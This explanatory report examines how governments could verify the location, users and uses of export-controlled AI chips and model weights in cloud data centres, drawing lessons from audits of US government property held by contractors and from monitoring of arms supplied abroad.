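# Verifying the location and use of AI chips and model weights held by cloud providers

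## What has to be tracked, and what verifying it means

Verifying the location and use of AI hardware and software means checking, with evidence beyond the holder's word, whether a sensitive item is where a government allowed it to be and whether an approved user is using it for approved work. The most important items are advanced AI chips and model weights. Advanced AI chips are processors that train or run large AI models and are fast enough to fall under US export controls. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that, with the code to run it, makes up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer's consent.

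Private companies hold most AI chips and model weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing for AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of that capacity is for rent. A company that rents out computing from data centres it runs is called a cloud provider, and one that specialises in AI chips is called a neocloud.

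The United States began restricting sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China in August 2022. Since then it has had to worry about diversion, the movement of an item to a place, user or use that it did not authorise. The chips are often in a third country, in a building whose operator neither made them nor uses them. Whoever physically holds an item is its custodian, whether or not they own it. Governments have long dealt with custodians of other equipment, such as contractors who work with government-owned tools and foreign armies that receive American missiles. That experience is a guide to what might work for chips. It is a poorer guide for weights, because a thief can copy them without removing anything.

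### Which chips count

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). The definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

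MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C) per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. A chip falls in the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its TPP per square millimetre of silicon is high enough.

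Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, shows how the sum works. Nvidia lists its speed at 8 bits as 3,958 trillion operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without it the speed is half, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification sheet for the university's own cluster. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, so the sum is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long and the answer is the same. At 64 bits it comes to only 4,288, but where the results differ BIS takes the highest. An H100 therefore has a little over three times the TPP that puts a chip under control. (Anyone who overlooks the sparsity footnote will get 31,664.)

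TPP is a property of a chip's design, so an H100 in a sealed crate has the same TPP as one running at full load. TPP determines whether the rules cover a chip, but it doesn't show where the chip is or how it is being used.

### Who handles the chips and the weights

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces the channels through which a chip designer such as Nvidia sells. Some customers buy directly from the designer. Others buy from a server builder, such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which mounts the chips in complete machines. The third channel runs through a few large distributors, which rarely deal with the final customer and instead sell to small resellers scattered around the world. The designer and the server builder are responsible for what happens after a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods.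 Under this legal standard, they also may not avoid finding out.

Chips may also never enter the country where their buyer is based, in which case the buyer's address on the paperwork doesn't help locate them. Singapore has investigated Megaspeed, a local cloud company that US authorities suspect of routing chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies the allegations. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia never entered Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

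In a January 2025 rule, since rescinded, BIS recognised that different companies may own a data centre building, guard it, own the machines inside, run their digital security and have access to their computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A colocation operator, for example, supplies space, power and cooling for machines that belong to its customers. Even when a company owns its chips, many groups may use them. Google's chips serve its own AI laboratory, its other businesses and outside cloud customers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains.

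Model developers are customers of cloud providers, and they also own model weights that those providers hold for them. Cloud providers run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own clients, and the developer may have no operational control over the machines involved, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also created an export control for the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. BIS later announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

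Two governments are also involved. The exporting government, here the United States, sets conditions on where the chips may go. The host government has the police, the customs records and the power to send someone into the facility.

In a hypothetical case involving all of these parties, a cloud provider runs a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers that it bought through a reseller. The chips have a combined TPP of about 158 million. A tenant registered in Singapore, whose ultimate parent is in China, rents several thousand of them. The provider uses some of the other chips to run an American developer's model for clients in the region, so its servers hold the developer's weights. The tenant is a restricted-country company, meaning that it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country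 Group D:5 in the regulations, which includes China). Under a US rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026, the provider may need a licence to keep serving the tenant.

The case is plausible. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of Johor's data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times.

### Four claims about one chip

Someone who reports that the Johor chips are "accounted for" could mean any of four things:

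1. This chip is here.
2. This is the chip on the record.
3. This company is using it.
4. The company is using it for this.

The record in the second claim is the accountable record, the official entry of which item exists, where it is and who is responsible for it. Any of the four claims can be true while the next is false, though people often conflate them.

Suppose a provider with 10,000 H100s on record sells 500 of them to a broker in Shenzhen, then borrows 500 from another operator for the week of an inspection. An inspector who only counts the chips will find 10,000 and miss the swap. To detect it, the inspector has to compare serial numbers, but these are only labels, and US prosecutors allege in a case brought in 2026 that smugglers stuck them on dummy servers. Attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement of its identity and the software it runs, is harder to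 fake.

Even if every serial number and signature matches, the provider's files could name the Singapore tenant as the user when the people logging in work for a sister company in China, to which the tenant has passed on its capacity without moving any chips. For some years Chinese companies had good reason to prefer this arrangement to smuggling. They could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, seemed free to rent time on them abroad. (BIS now maintains that its rules had forbidden this since 2023.) Nvidia is making a tool called Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes it as already covering more than 100,000 chips and confirming the hardware's identity and location. It would not catch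 this arrangement, because identity and location are only the first two claims and the Johor provider would pass on both.

Finally, the files may name the right company but misstate how it uses the chips. It might declare that they rank products for an online shop but train a language model on them at night. That difference can decide whether the arrangement is legal, even though the tenant and the chips are the same. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the remote-access rule exempts data centres serving such a tenant only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests content or goods, and only if the exporter reports the arrangement. A system that generates new content does not qualify.

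The evidence also becomes less reliable further down the list. An inspector can see a chip, and a chip can prove its identity with a key. Identifying the user means reading company registers and ownership filings, which people can falsify. Use is harder still to establish, since much of what an outsider knows about it comes from the user. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods by how reliably they would expose a violation. The three rated "high" all concern location, and no method for checking users or uses is rated above "medium". They describe the ratings as their own untested judgement, but the order is what one would expect. They also treat identity as part of location, but the two are better kept separate because counting chips and checking serial numbers catch different frauds.

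This scheme fits weights badly because copies of the same file can be on the provider's servers in Johor and on a laptop in another country at the same time. For weights, it is more useful to ask who can read and copy them.

### Five conditions for an accountability system

Whether the items are rifles, machine tools or chips, a system for keeping account of things in other people's hands needs five conditions to hold:

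1. The government has a claim on the holder, through ownership, a contract, a licence or its power over the territory.
2. An inspector can tell each item from every other.
3. The holder keeps a record and reports it.
4. Someone else can check the record.
5. Failure costs the holder something.

Each depends on the others. Inspectors can verify little without a register to compare with the racks, and even a perfect register is of little use if they aren't allowed to visit.

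The Johor data centre meets some of the conditions better than others. The United States bases its claim on export law, not ownership of the chips. The US government says this law "follows the goods" into foreign hands, and enforces it abroad with civil penalties, indictments and requests for extradition. Malaysia bases its claim on territory. Since July 2025 it has had its own requirements for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance American AI chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The second condition is the easiest for chips to meet because they have serial numbers and built-in keys, but weights fail it completely because every copy of a file is the same.

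Malaysia does not yet have an adequate record. In November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), because operators had never had to disclose such details, most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and a colocation operator may not be able to see who finally uses the computing. A planned law would make data centres declare their electricity use and the number of chips they import, though only chips under US export controls. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the minister has not said whether they would also have to give the chips' models and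 serial numbers. It also relays an objection from the website Tom's Hardware that it is "virtually impossible" to work out how many chips a site has from its power consumption alone. A count of chips would help with only the first of the four claims.

Without a record of chips, a government has little to check. On 12 November, Johari said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. Six days later, he said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules, and that he would need to see the shipping manifests before accusing anyone, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Both statements can be true, because re-exporting chips doesn't always break US rules, but a government with its own list of chips could have looked up the answer.

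The consequences of failure depend on who requires verification. A US indictment is a serious matter for a reseller, but TechRadar notes that Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a neocloud that fails to comply with its new measures.

### A chance of detection

Even when all five conditions hold, an inspection has only some probability of catching a substitution. Suppose again that 500 of the 10,000 chips in Johor are not the ones on the record. An inspector who picks 60 at random, and recognises every wrong chip on sight, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^60). If the provider has replaced only 50 chips, the same sample has about a 26% chance of including one, and the inspector would have to test nearly 600 to get back to 95%. If the fakes are good enough that the inspector recognises a wrong chip only half the time, the chance of detecting the 500-chip substitution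 with a sample of 60 falls from 95% to about 78%.

Imperfect verification may be enough. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a method is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler can still evade it, and that combining several imperfect methods adds to the cost. A provider that could lose its licence may well be unwilling to take even a one-in-four risk of being caught, though a shell company that expects to close within the year probably will take it.

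A mismatch does not prove diversion either, because operators also remove chips that fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre that found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a data centre the size of the one in Johor would replace some 45 chips a year, and an investigator would have to rule those out first.

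## How governments account for their own property in contractors' hands

A government has its strongest claim on a custodian when it owns the equipment. Private companies hold a great deal of US government property, from test instruments to aircraft parts. The Defense Department valued such property at $220 billion or more in 2014 and has not produced a newer figure since, according to *Audit of DoD Efforts to Remediate Financial Statement Material Weaknesses* (2025) by the DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. Detailed rules cover this property, and auditors regularly go and look for it, so there is good evidence of how well the rules work.

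### Who owns, who holds and who pays

The rules are in Part 45 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, and in a standard contract clause, *52.245-1 Government Property* (2021). Officials are rewriting the FAR. They posted a new Part 45 in September 2025, according to *New Model Deviation Text for Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45* (2025), and departments are adopting the rewritten parts one by one. The Department of Commerce's *PM 2026 06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025), for example, set a start date of 15 January 2026.

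Government-furnished property is property that the government owns and provides to a contractor for use on a contract. Contractor-acquired property is property that the contractor buys or makes for the contract but that the government owns. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, in which the government pays the contractor's expenses, the government takes ownership of anything the contractor buys as a direct cost when the vendor delivers it. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor normally keeps what it buys.

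The government keeps title to property it furnishes, even if the contractor bolts it into its own machine. The contractor has custody and must look after the property, but the government usually bears the cost if it is lost. Under the standard clause, the contractor pays only if insurance or another party covers the loss, if the contractor's managers acted in bad faith, or if the government had withdrawn its acceptance of the risk in writing because the contractor managed property badly and did not correct the problem.

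### From handover to return

Contractors normally supply their own equipment. If the Air Force wants to lend a repair company an oscilloscope, the contracting officer, who acts for the government, must first justify the loan. Under the rewritten rules, which the Department of Energy's *Part 45* (2025) reproduces, the officer must show that the benefit significantly outweighs the cost of administering the property and that the government cannot meet its needs another way.

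The government lists the oscilloscope when it invites bids, and the Defense Department attaches a list of furnished property to the contract. The list gives the manufacturer, model, quantity and cost. If officials need to track items individually, it also gives a unique item identifier, a code that belongs to only one object, such as a serial number. A national stock number is a 13-digit code shared by every oscilloscope of the same type, and the equivalent for chips would be a model name such as "H100".

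When the oscilloscope arrives, the company documents its receipt, reports any damage or shortage, and tags or stamps it as government property. It creates a record with up to ten entries, including the identifier, cost, contract number and location. The company may use the oscilloscope only for that contract, unless the government agrees otherwise, and may not strip it for parts. It must also periodically count the government property it holds, though the FAR clause sets no interval.

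If the oscilloscope goes missing, the company must investigate and report the loss as soon as it knows the facts. The report must include the last known location, the cause, and whether the item was sensitive or export-controlled. The company remains responsible for the oscilloscope until the government formally releases the company from that responsibility, for instance after the company ships the oscilloscope back on government instructions or an official accepts the company's account of the loss. The company must impose the same terms on its subcontractors. Government inspectors may enter the company's sites at reasonable times, but they need the company's consent to enter a subcontractor's.

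The Defense Department's online Government-Furnished Property Module is meant to link these steps. When the department ships an item, its own accountable record should show the item as in transit. After the contractor acknowledges receipt in the module, the module notifies the department's record system, and the record then shows the item in the contractor's custody. Contractors also use the module to report losses and to ask what to do with items they no longer need. A contract clause issued in January 2024 requires them to use it.

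For many defence contracts, the Defense Contract Management Agency is responsible for checking that contractors do all this. It is supposed to review a contractor's property system every one to three years, depending on the risk.

### What auditors found on the shelves

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For *DOD Financial Management* (2026), GAO auditors checked Air Force equipment that contractors held at five sites. They picked entries from the Air Force's record systems and looked for the objects, then picked objects at the sites and looked for the entries.

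Two of the three record systems did well. At a Raytheon plant in Tucson, the auditors verified all 187 aircraft-mounted pods on record. At two air bases, they found all 134 trucks and other items in their sample, but at one base they could not match two of the 17 objects they had picked on site to a record.

The Air Force's Stock Control System did much worse. At one site 14 of 58 sampled entries were wrong, and at another 31 of 68 were. Together that is 36% of the sample. GAO's online summary describes the result by saying that auditors couldn't locate about a third of the sampled items. That sounds like a great deal of missing equipment, but the full report breaks the 45 errors down as follows:

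| What was wrong with the entry | Number |
|---|---|
| The contractor had already returned the item | 14 |
| The quantity did not match the contractor's records or the auditors' count | 17 |
| The item was missing | 11 |
| The item should not have been listed as equipment | 3 |

The auditors classed only 11 of the 126 items, about 9%, as missing. Some of the 17 mismatched quantities may reflect further losses, but the returned and misclassified items are plainly bookkeeping errors.

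The results were more worrying when the auditors started with objects and looked for the matching records. At the second site, they picked 36 objects and could not match 27 of them to an Air Force entry. Of those 27, 21 were not in the contractor's records either, so someone could remove them without creating a discrepancy in either set of records.

GAO traces the errors to two causes. The Stock Control System has no field for serial numbers, so if a contractor holds five identical heaters and returns one, the Air Force cannot tell which entry to close. The Air Force also did not follow its own procedure for returns, which required a team of officials to plan them. The responsible office never formed that team. Contractors arranged returns directly with logistics staff, and the official who kept the record might not hear about them.

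Five sites are too few to show whether the good results elsewhere come from serial numbers or from the kind of property tracked. One of the two accurate systems has a field for serial numbers, but it also covers trucks, which are harder to lose than parts such as gear adapters. The Air Force says it is adding serial numbers to the Stock Control System.

### Seven record systems and one connection

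The Air Force's problems are part of a much older Defense Department problem. The department's auditors have reported a serious weakness in its accounts for contractor-held property every year since fiscal 2001. The department first promised to fix it by the end of fiscal 2005, moved the date seven times and most recently settled on fiscal 2026. Some of the Navy's plans run to 2030.

The DoD Inspector General examined why the repairs were taking so long. The audit team read policies and plans and interviewed officials between June 2024 and July 2025, but did not count any equipment. It found that the Army, Navy and Air Force used seven record systems for this property and that only one exchanged data directly with the online module. Staff had to type entries into the other six. The department had ordered contractors to report to the module, but had only suggested that the armed services connect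 their systems to it.

Connecting them all would give the department a better record of what its contractors report, but the department would still need a way to verify those reports. According to the audit, nobody has set out how to check whether the items contractors enter in the module exist, or whether the list is complete.

The Navy gave a more favorable account of its records in its comments on the audit, saying it had reconciled $8.9 billion of the $9 billion of furnished property in one inventory category. The figures are the Navy's own, and they measure value, so a few expensive items that match could outweigh many cheap ones that don't.

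### A million lost aircraft parts

The parties disagree about whether the rules apply to spare parts for the F-35 fighter. The countries that fly the F-35 share a pool of parts, which the US Defense Department owns. When a mechanic installs a part in an aircraft, ownership of the part passes to the country that owns the aircraft. Two main contractors manage the pool, but many of the parts are at more than 50 other facilities around the world.

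According to GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023), over a million parts worth more than $85 million were lost, damaged or destroyed at one of the two contractors between May 2018 and October 2022. The average value was about $85 a part, so many were probably small items such as bolts and screws, but the losses also included 34 actuator doors together worth over $3.2 million. The F-35 program office, which manages the aircraft for the Defense Department, had reviewed less than 2% of the losses to decide who was liable. The contractor had not reported about 940,000 of them to the office. GAO compiled these totals from several incomplete lists, and officials told it that the true totals may be significantly higher.

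Much of the trouble came from a dispute, going back to 2015, over whether the parts were government-furnished property. The program office said they were, because the government owned them and contractors held them. The contractor with the million losses argued that the parts stopped being furnished property once the government had accepted them, because nobody had amended the contract to put them back on it. Two offices of the Defense Contract Management Agency took opposite sides.

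As a result, the contractor logged its losses in spreadsheets outside the module, and the agency's Fort Worth office left most of the parts out of its reviews. The program office spent about $12 million on an inventory and still could not say how many parts it had, where they were or what they cost. The other main contractor accepted that its parts were furnished property and reported losses through the module. GAO did not collect that contractor's loss figures, so it is unknown whether it lost fewer parts.

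In March 2023 the department sent the first contractor a contract change that would have listed the parts. The contractor rejected it 13 days later. All four of the report's recommendations were still open in July 2025, when GAO last described its attempts to get an update.

### Why the system fails

The American system has rules for all five conditions of accountability, but the F-35 dispute shows that even an owner's claim on the holder can be weak in practice. Although the government clearly owned the parts, a contractor's duty to record them and report losses comes from the contract, and this contractor read the contract as not covering these parts. The Stock Control System does not meet the requirement that an inspector be able to tell one item from another.

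The government also can't simply rely on the contractors' records. For *DOD Financial Management* (2025), GAO tested 270 records of property that contractors had acquired on the government's account, 90 at each of three sites. It checked five entries in each record, including the identifier, location and cost, and found at least one mistake in 116 records (43%). Any mistake counted, even a wrong purchase date, so the figure doesn't mean that 116 items were missing. GAO also found 917 specialised or expensive items, worth about $109 million, that were not in the government's record systems because officials had not ordered their formal delivery. Contractors had acquired some of them as early as 2018.

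Independent checks might have caught such mistakes, but the Defense Contract Management Agency had not done all the required checks for five of the seven audited contracts it oversaw. Careless contractors also have little to fear, because the government usually bears the cost of a loss. Its main threat is to make the contractor pay instead, but it cannot decide who should pay for a lost F-35 part until someone reviews the loss.

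None of these audits reports a theft. When the auditors could identify a cause, it was usually an unrecorded return, a missing identifier or a disagreement about who had to keep the record. But the same failures would make theft hard to notice. GAO points out that the Defense Department does not know whether the F-35 losses were accidental or deliberate.

### Chips that the government owns

The property rules would apply almost unchanged to chips that a government owns and a company runs. The supercomputers at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories are already close to this arrangement, since the government owns them and contractors operate them.

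Suppose an agency bought 1,000 H100s and placed them with a cloud provider in Virginia. The contract could list every chip by serial number. The chips would remain government property even when installed in the provider's servers, and the provider could not rent them to anyone else without permission. Government staff could visit to inspect the chips and records, and any report of a lost chip would have to identify the chip as export-controlled.

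A physical count would provide good evidence that the chips were in the building and were the ones on the record, but much less evidence about who was using them. The clause prohibits unauthorised use, but a count would not detect it, so the agency would also have to ask for usage records. If the agency also loaded its own model onto the chips, the clause would not cover the weights, because the FAR defines property as tangible and expressly excludes software and intellectual property.

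The operator would need to record repairs carefully, since a data centre the size of the one in Johor might replace some 45 chips a year. Each time, it would return one chip and receive another, and unrecorded returns were one of the main faults in the Air Force's system. If nobody updated the record, a year of ordinary repairs would produce almost as many mismatches as a thief would by replacing 50 chips with fakes.

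An agency that only rents computing is buying a service, so it gets none of these rights over the hardware. Under a fixed-price contract, the provider normally keeps title to the chips it buys to deliver the service. The government could get title under a cost-reimbursement contract if the provider charged the chips to the contract as a direct cost. It would then also have to track the chips and eventually dispose of them, which is one reason the rules tell officials to avoid furnishing property unless they have a strong case.

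### Chips that belong to someone else

In Johor, the United States relies on export law instead of title, so it has no property clause to enforce, but it could still use the same kind of bookkeeping. The exporter could list each chip by serial number before shipment, and the provider could confirm receipt in the same system. A chip that left the factory but never arrived would show up as an open entry. After that, the provider would report every replacement, with the old and new serial numbers.

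Inspectors could also use the auditors' two-way test. They would look for each chip on the list to find out whether any had left Johor. They would also check the serial numbers of the chips in the racks against the list to find undeclared ones, such as those a smuggler might be storing in the data centre.

The F-35 case also suggests that governments should decide, before the chips ship, who must report on them. Otherwise, any of the companies that handle a chip on its way to Johor could plausibly say that the record was someone else's job. The Defense Department tried to add its list after the contractor had the parts, and the contractor could refuse. An exporting government has more leverage before the chips leave the country.

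## How governments monitor arms they have sold or given abroad

When the United States sells or gives a missile to a foreign army, the missile normally becomes that army's property. American officials don't have the owner's rights they have over an oscilloscope lent to a contractor, so they rely on the recipient's promises, made before delivery, to use the missile only for approved purposes, to keep it secure and not to pass it on without American consent. End-use monitoring means checking whether recipients keep these promises. It is a closer model for the data centre in Johor than the property rules are, because the United States doesn't own the chips there either.

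### Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern

Congress made end-use monitoring compulsory in 1996. The law requires, "to the extent practicable", only "reasonable assurance" that recipients obey the restrictions on the arms. GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025) explains that the Defense Department set up the Golden Sentry programme in response. It covers transfers between governments, and staff at American embassies do most of the checking.

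Most equipment gets only routine monitoring. Embassy staff must look at one item, or one group of items, in each country every quarter, and can do so while on other business. A stricter tier, called enhanced monitoring, covers 19 types of item, including night-vision devices and certain missiles. The Defense Department puts an item in this tier if it contains sensitive technology, is especially easy to divert, or could do serious damage in the wrong hands, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024).

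The rules for an enhanced-tier item, such as a Stinger anti-aircraft missile, are as follows:

1. The armed service that supplies the missile files its serial number in a central database. If the missile is going to a war zone, the service must do this before shipment.
2. Embassy staff check the serial number within 90 days of the missile's arrival.
3. Every year, they count all such missiles in the country by serial number and inspect the places where the recipient stores them.
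4. The recipient gets the State Department's written consent before it gives the missile to anyone else, scraps it or changes its use.
5. If the recipient fires, loses or destroys the missile, it reports the serial number, and officials move the entry to an inactive list.

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *End Use Monitoring*, the chapter of its manual that governs Golden Sentry, also has procedures for verifying that a recipient has demilitarised scrapped equipment so that nobody can use it as a weapon again. Disposal records are much poorer for routine equipment. GAO found that the database does not show whether a routine item is still in service, so a truck scrapped years ago looks the same as one in daily use.

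When a foreign buyer purchases arms directly from an American company, the State Department licenses the sale and may check it under a programme called Blue Lantern rather than Golden Sentry. Before State grants a licence, embassy staff may check whether the buyer is a real organisation with a plausible need for the goods. After delivery, they may visit to see whether the goods arrived and who has them. State picks cases that look risky and leaves most sales unchecked, and nobody counts every item each year. If a check goes badly, State can refuse the licence or put the buyer on a watch list. Chips are also sold between companies, so Blue Lantern is formally the closer equivalent, and BIS runs similar checks on civilian exports. Golden Sentry's enhanced tier is more instructive, though, because it tries to track every item and auditors have measured how well it does so.

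### What the Ukraine figures count

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Golden Sentry had to operate in conditions its rules were not written for. American staff left Kyiv, and the US military command for Europe suspended their inspections just as thousands of enhanced-tier weapons began to arrive. In July, American staff began counting some of the weapons at transit hubs in Poland. In late 2022, Ukraine agreed to count weapons itself and report the results, usually every quarter. The Defense Department supplied barcode scanners, and Ukrainian forces had ten of them, all at depots behind the front.

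The database marks an item as late if nobody counts it within 90 days of its entry or within a year of the previous count. A late item may be missing, or it may be in a depot that nobody has visited. The figures below come from the 2024 evaluation and the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). The last value percentage is calculated from the dollar amounts.

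| Date | Share of items late | Share of value late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2023 | 87% | not given |
| 2 June 2023 | 60% | 59% ($1.005 billion of $1.699 billion) |
| 12 July 2023 | 56% | not given |
| 31 May 2024 | 12% | about 8% ($200 million of $2.61 billion) |

In June 2023 the two shares were almost the same, so they are easy to confuse. Anyone who says that the rate fell "from 59% to 12%" is comparing a share of value with a share of items. The fall was large on either measure. (The follow-up's own table of percentage changes implies that nearer 10% of items were late in May 2024, and the evaluators don't explain the difference.)

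The late rate also leaves out weapons missing from the database, because the 90 days begin when a weapon is entered. In February 2023 the database was missing more than half of the Stinger gripstocks that Ukraine had received. A gripstock is the reusable handle and trigger that a soldier attaches to each new missile. The Army had emailed the serial numbers of many of them in March 2022, but staff at the Defense Security Cooperation Agency overlooked the email and did not enter them until 14 months later. Deadlines in the database could also be wrong. Of 174 sampled items, 73 had an incorrect date for the next count, and the evaluators found other entries with due dates in 1970 and 2043.

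The first evaluation did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons. The Pentagon's policy office objected to its conclusions, arguing that the United States could reasonably judge that Ukraine was complying and that a perfectly up-to-date inventory was not practicable in a war. Both positions are defensible. An overdue count is poor evidence of diversion, but without counts, the United States has to rely on other information to be confident that Ukraine is complying.

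### Why the late rate fell

Scanning and self-reporting increased the number of counts. Of the 174 sampled items that had entered the database between October 2022 and February 2023, American staff had counted 36% and Ukrainian staff another 42%. The evaluators also sampled 129 gripstocks and Javelin launch units, the reusable sights for an anti-tank missile, that had entered the database before the scanners arrived. As of March 2023, nobody had counted 121 of them. This result was more worrying because an army keeps such equipment after each shot, so most of it should still have existed. The samples contain different mixes of weapons, and the Poland hubs also became busier over this period, so the scanners don't explain all of the improvement.

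Much of the later improvement came from clearing old entries. Ukraine had at first reported the number of missiles it had fired but not their serial numbers, so thousands of spent missiles stayed in the database as active and overdue for a count. Ukraine's report for the first quarter of 2024 identified weapons that it had fired, lost or seen destroyed. About half of those losses dated from before November 2023. Weapons that officials moved to the inactive list no longer counted as overdue.

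This made the record more accurate, but the Americans still had no independent evidence of what had happened to each missile. For a missile fired at the front, they usually have only the Ukrainian army's report. Ukraine mistakenly listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or fired and later found them in its own stocks. A dishonest official could make the same kind of entry to hide a sale.

Loss reports were also slow at first. Ukraine's agreements with the United States required a written report within 30 days, but five reports received between October 2022 and February 2023, covering 44 night-vision devices, came an average of about 246 days after the loss. By then an investigator would have had little chance of finding out what happened.

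The armed services told evaluators in 2024 that they had become better at filing serial numbers before shipment. In a new sample, the agency had entered 137 of 141 items in the database within 45 days of their transfer to Ukraine, and 100 of those within a week. That is good by the programme's standards, but it does not show how many serial numbers the services filed before shipment.

### Weapons that arrived through a third country

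The follow-up found the worst gaps in records for weapons that another country had bought from the United States and then passed on to Ukraine. Of the 175 it sampled, 52 (30%) had no record of any count in Ukraine or on the way there. Only one of the 50 Stinger missiles in the sample had a record of a first count. In a separate sample of 173 weapons from all sources, seven had no record of a count, and all seven had come through third countries.

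Donor countries had to get the State Department's approval for each transfer, but no agreement made anyone responsible for telling the American embassy offices in the donor and recipient countries. The department used to send its approvals to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency but stopped because they introduced errors into the database. Evaluators interviewed 13 embassy offices in donor countries. Nine said they had no part in the decisions, and only two said they consistently heard about the shipments.

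As a result, a weapon might be in Ukraine while the database still assigned it to the donor. The database could also list a weapon in Ukraine while the donor still had it. In September 2023 officials added a batch of Stinger missiles and gripstocks to Ukraine's list because the State Department had approved their transfer, although the approval showed only that a government intended to send them. Eight months later almost none of them had a record of being counted, and an American official in the donor country believed that they had never left.

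### Israel before and during the war

As of November 2024, only 44% of the enhanced-tier articles available for inspection in Israel had an up-to-date check, down from 69% before the war with Hamas began in October 2023, according to Dayton Daily News. Checks on the other 56% were more than 30 days overdue. The public version of the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) is partly redacted and does not identify the weapons.

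The Jerusalem Post and Noury (2025) in Defense News use the same percentages but say that the Pentagon "maintained records" for only 44% of the items, which suggests that the rest had no records. Dayton Daily News's narrower description is more plausible because it also explains the remaining 56%. On that description, both percentages count items, not value, and exclude weapons that Israel had deployed and could not show to an inspector.

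The pre-war figure is more troubling for anyone hoping to copy the programme. Nearly a third of the available items lacked an up-to-date check even before the recipient, a close ally, was fighting a major war. The Jerusalem Post nevertheless describes the embassy office as largely compliant in that period.

After October 2023, travel restrictions and staff shortages made the yearly counts harder. Many entries also lacked a current code showing whether Israel had deployed, stored or used the weapon. Neither US Central Command nor the Defense Security Cooperation Agency inspected the embassy office, though an inspection might have revealed the problem sooner. According to The Jerusalem Post, the auditors stressed that gaps in monitoring did not imply that Israel had misused anything. Central Command and the agency agreed to review the office in 2026.

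### Applying the rules to chips

The experience in Ukraine strengthens the case for listing chips by serial number before they leave for Johor. Filing the numbers takes little work at that point because the manufacturer already has them, whereas American officials in Ukraine had to reconstruct many entries from weapons that had already arrived. The manufacturer could also file the public half of each chip's attestation key, which would help if someone moved or forged a label. Labels can also fail without tampering. In 2020 the DoD Office of Inspector General recommended permanent markings on night-vision devices because their serial-number stickers could fall off or become illegible.

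The experience with third-country weapons suggests that chip resales should require both approval and confirmation of delivery. If the Johor provider wanted to sell 500 chips to a data centre in Thailand, it would first need approval. BIS would then tell the officials responsible for both countries, the seller would report the shipment, and the buyer would confirm the serial numbers on arrival. Until that confirmation, the record should show the chips as in transit. If the rule required only approval, officials might not know whether the chips had been moved, as with the Stingers that may never have left.

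Self-reporting is attractive because visits take a lot of time. One American embassy office told evaluators that a senior official had to travel to more than 50 locations a year for enhanced monitoring. The manual allows recipients to report their own counts only in a hostile environment, but 11 of the 13 embassy offices thought self-reporting could also save time or money in peacetime. The DoD Office of Inspector General wanted more analysis first and noted that officials would still have to visit sites and check some of the items themselves.

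The same division of work would suit a data centre. The provider would report the serial numbers of all 10,000 chips every quarter, and an inspector would arrive with the latest list and check a random sample. A sample of 60 would usually expose a swap of 500 chips. The inspector would have specific entries to test, and the provider couldn't know in advance which ones the inspector would choose.

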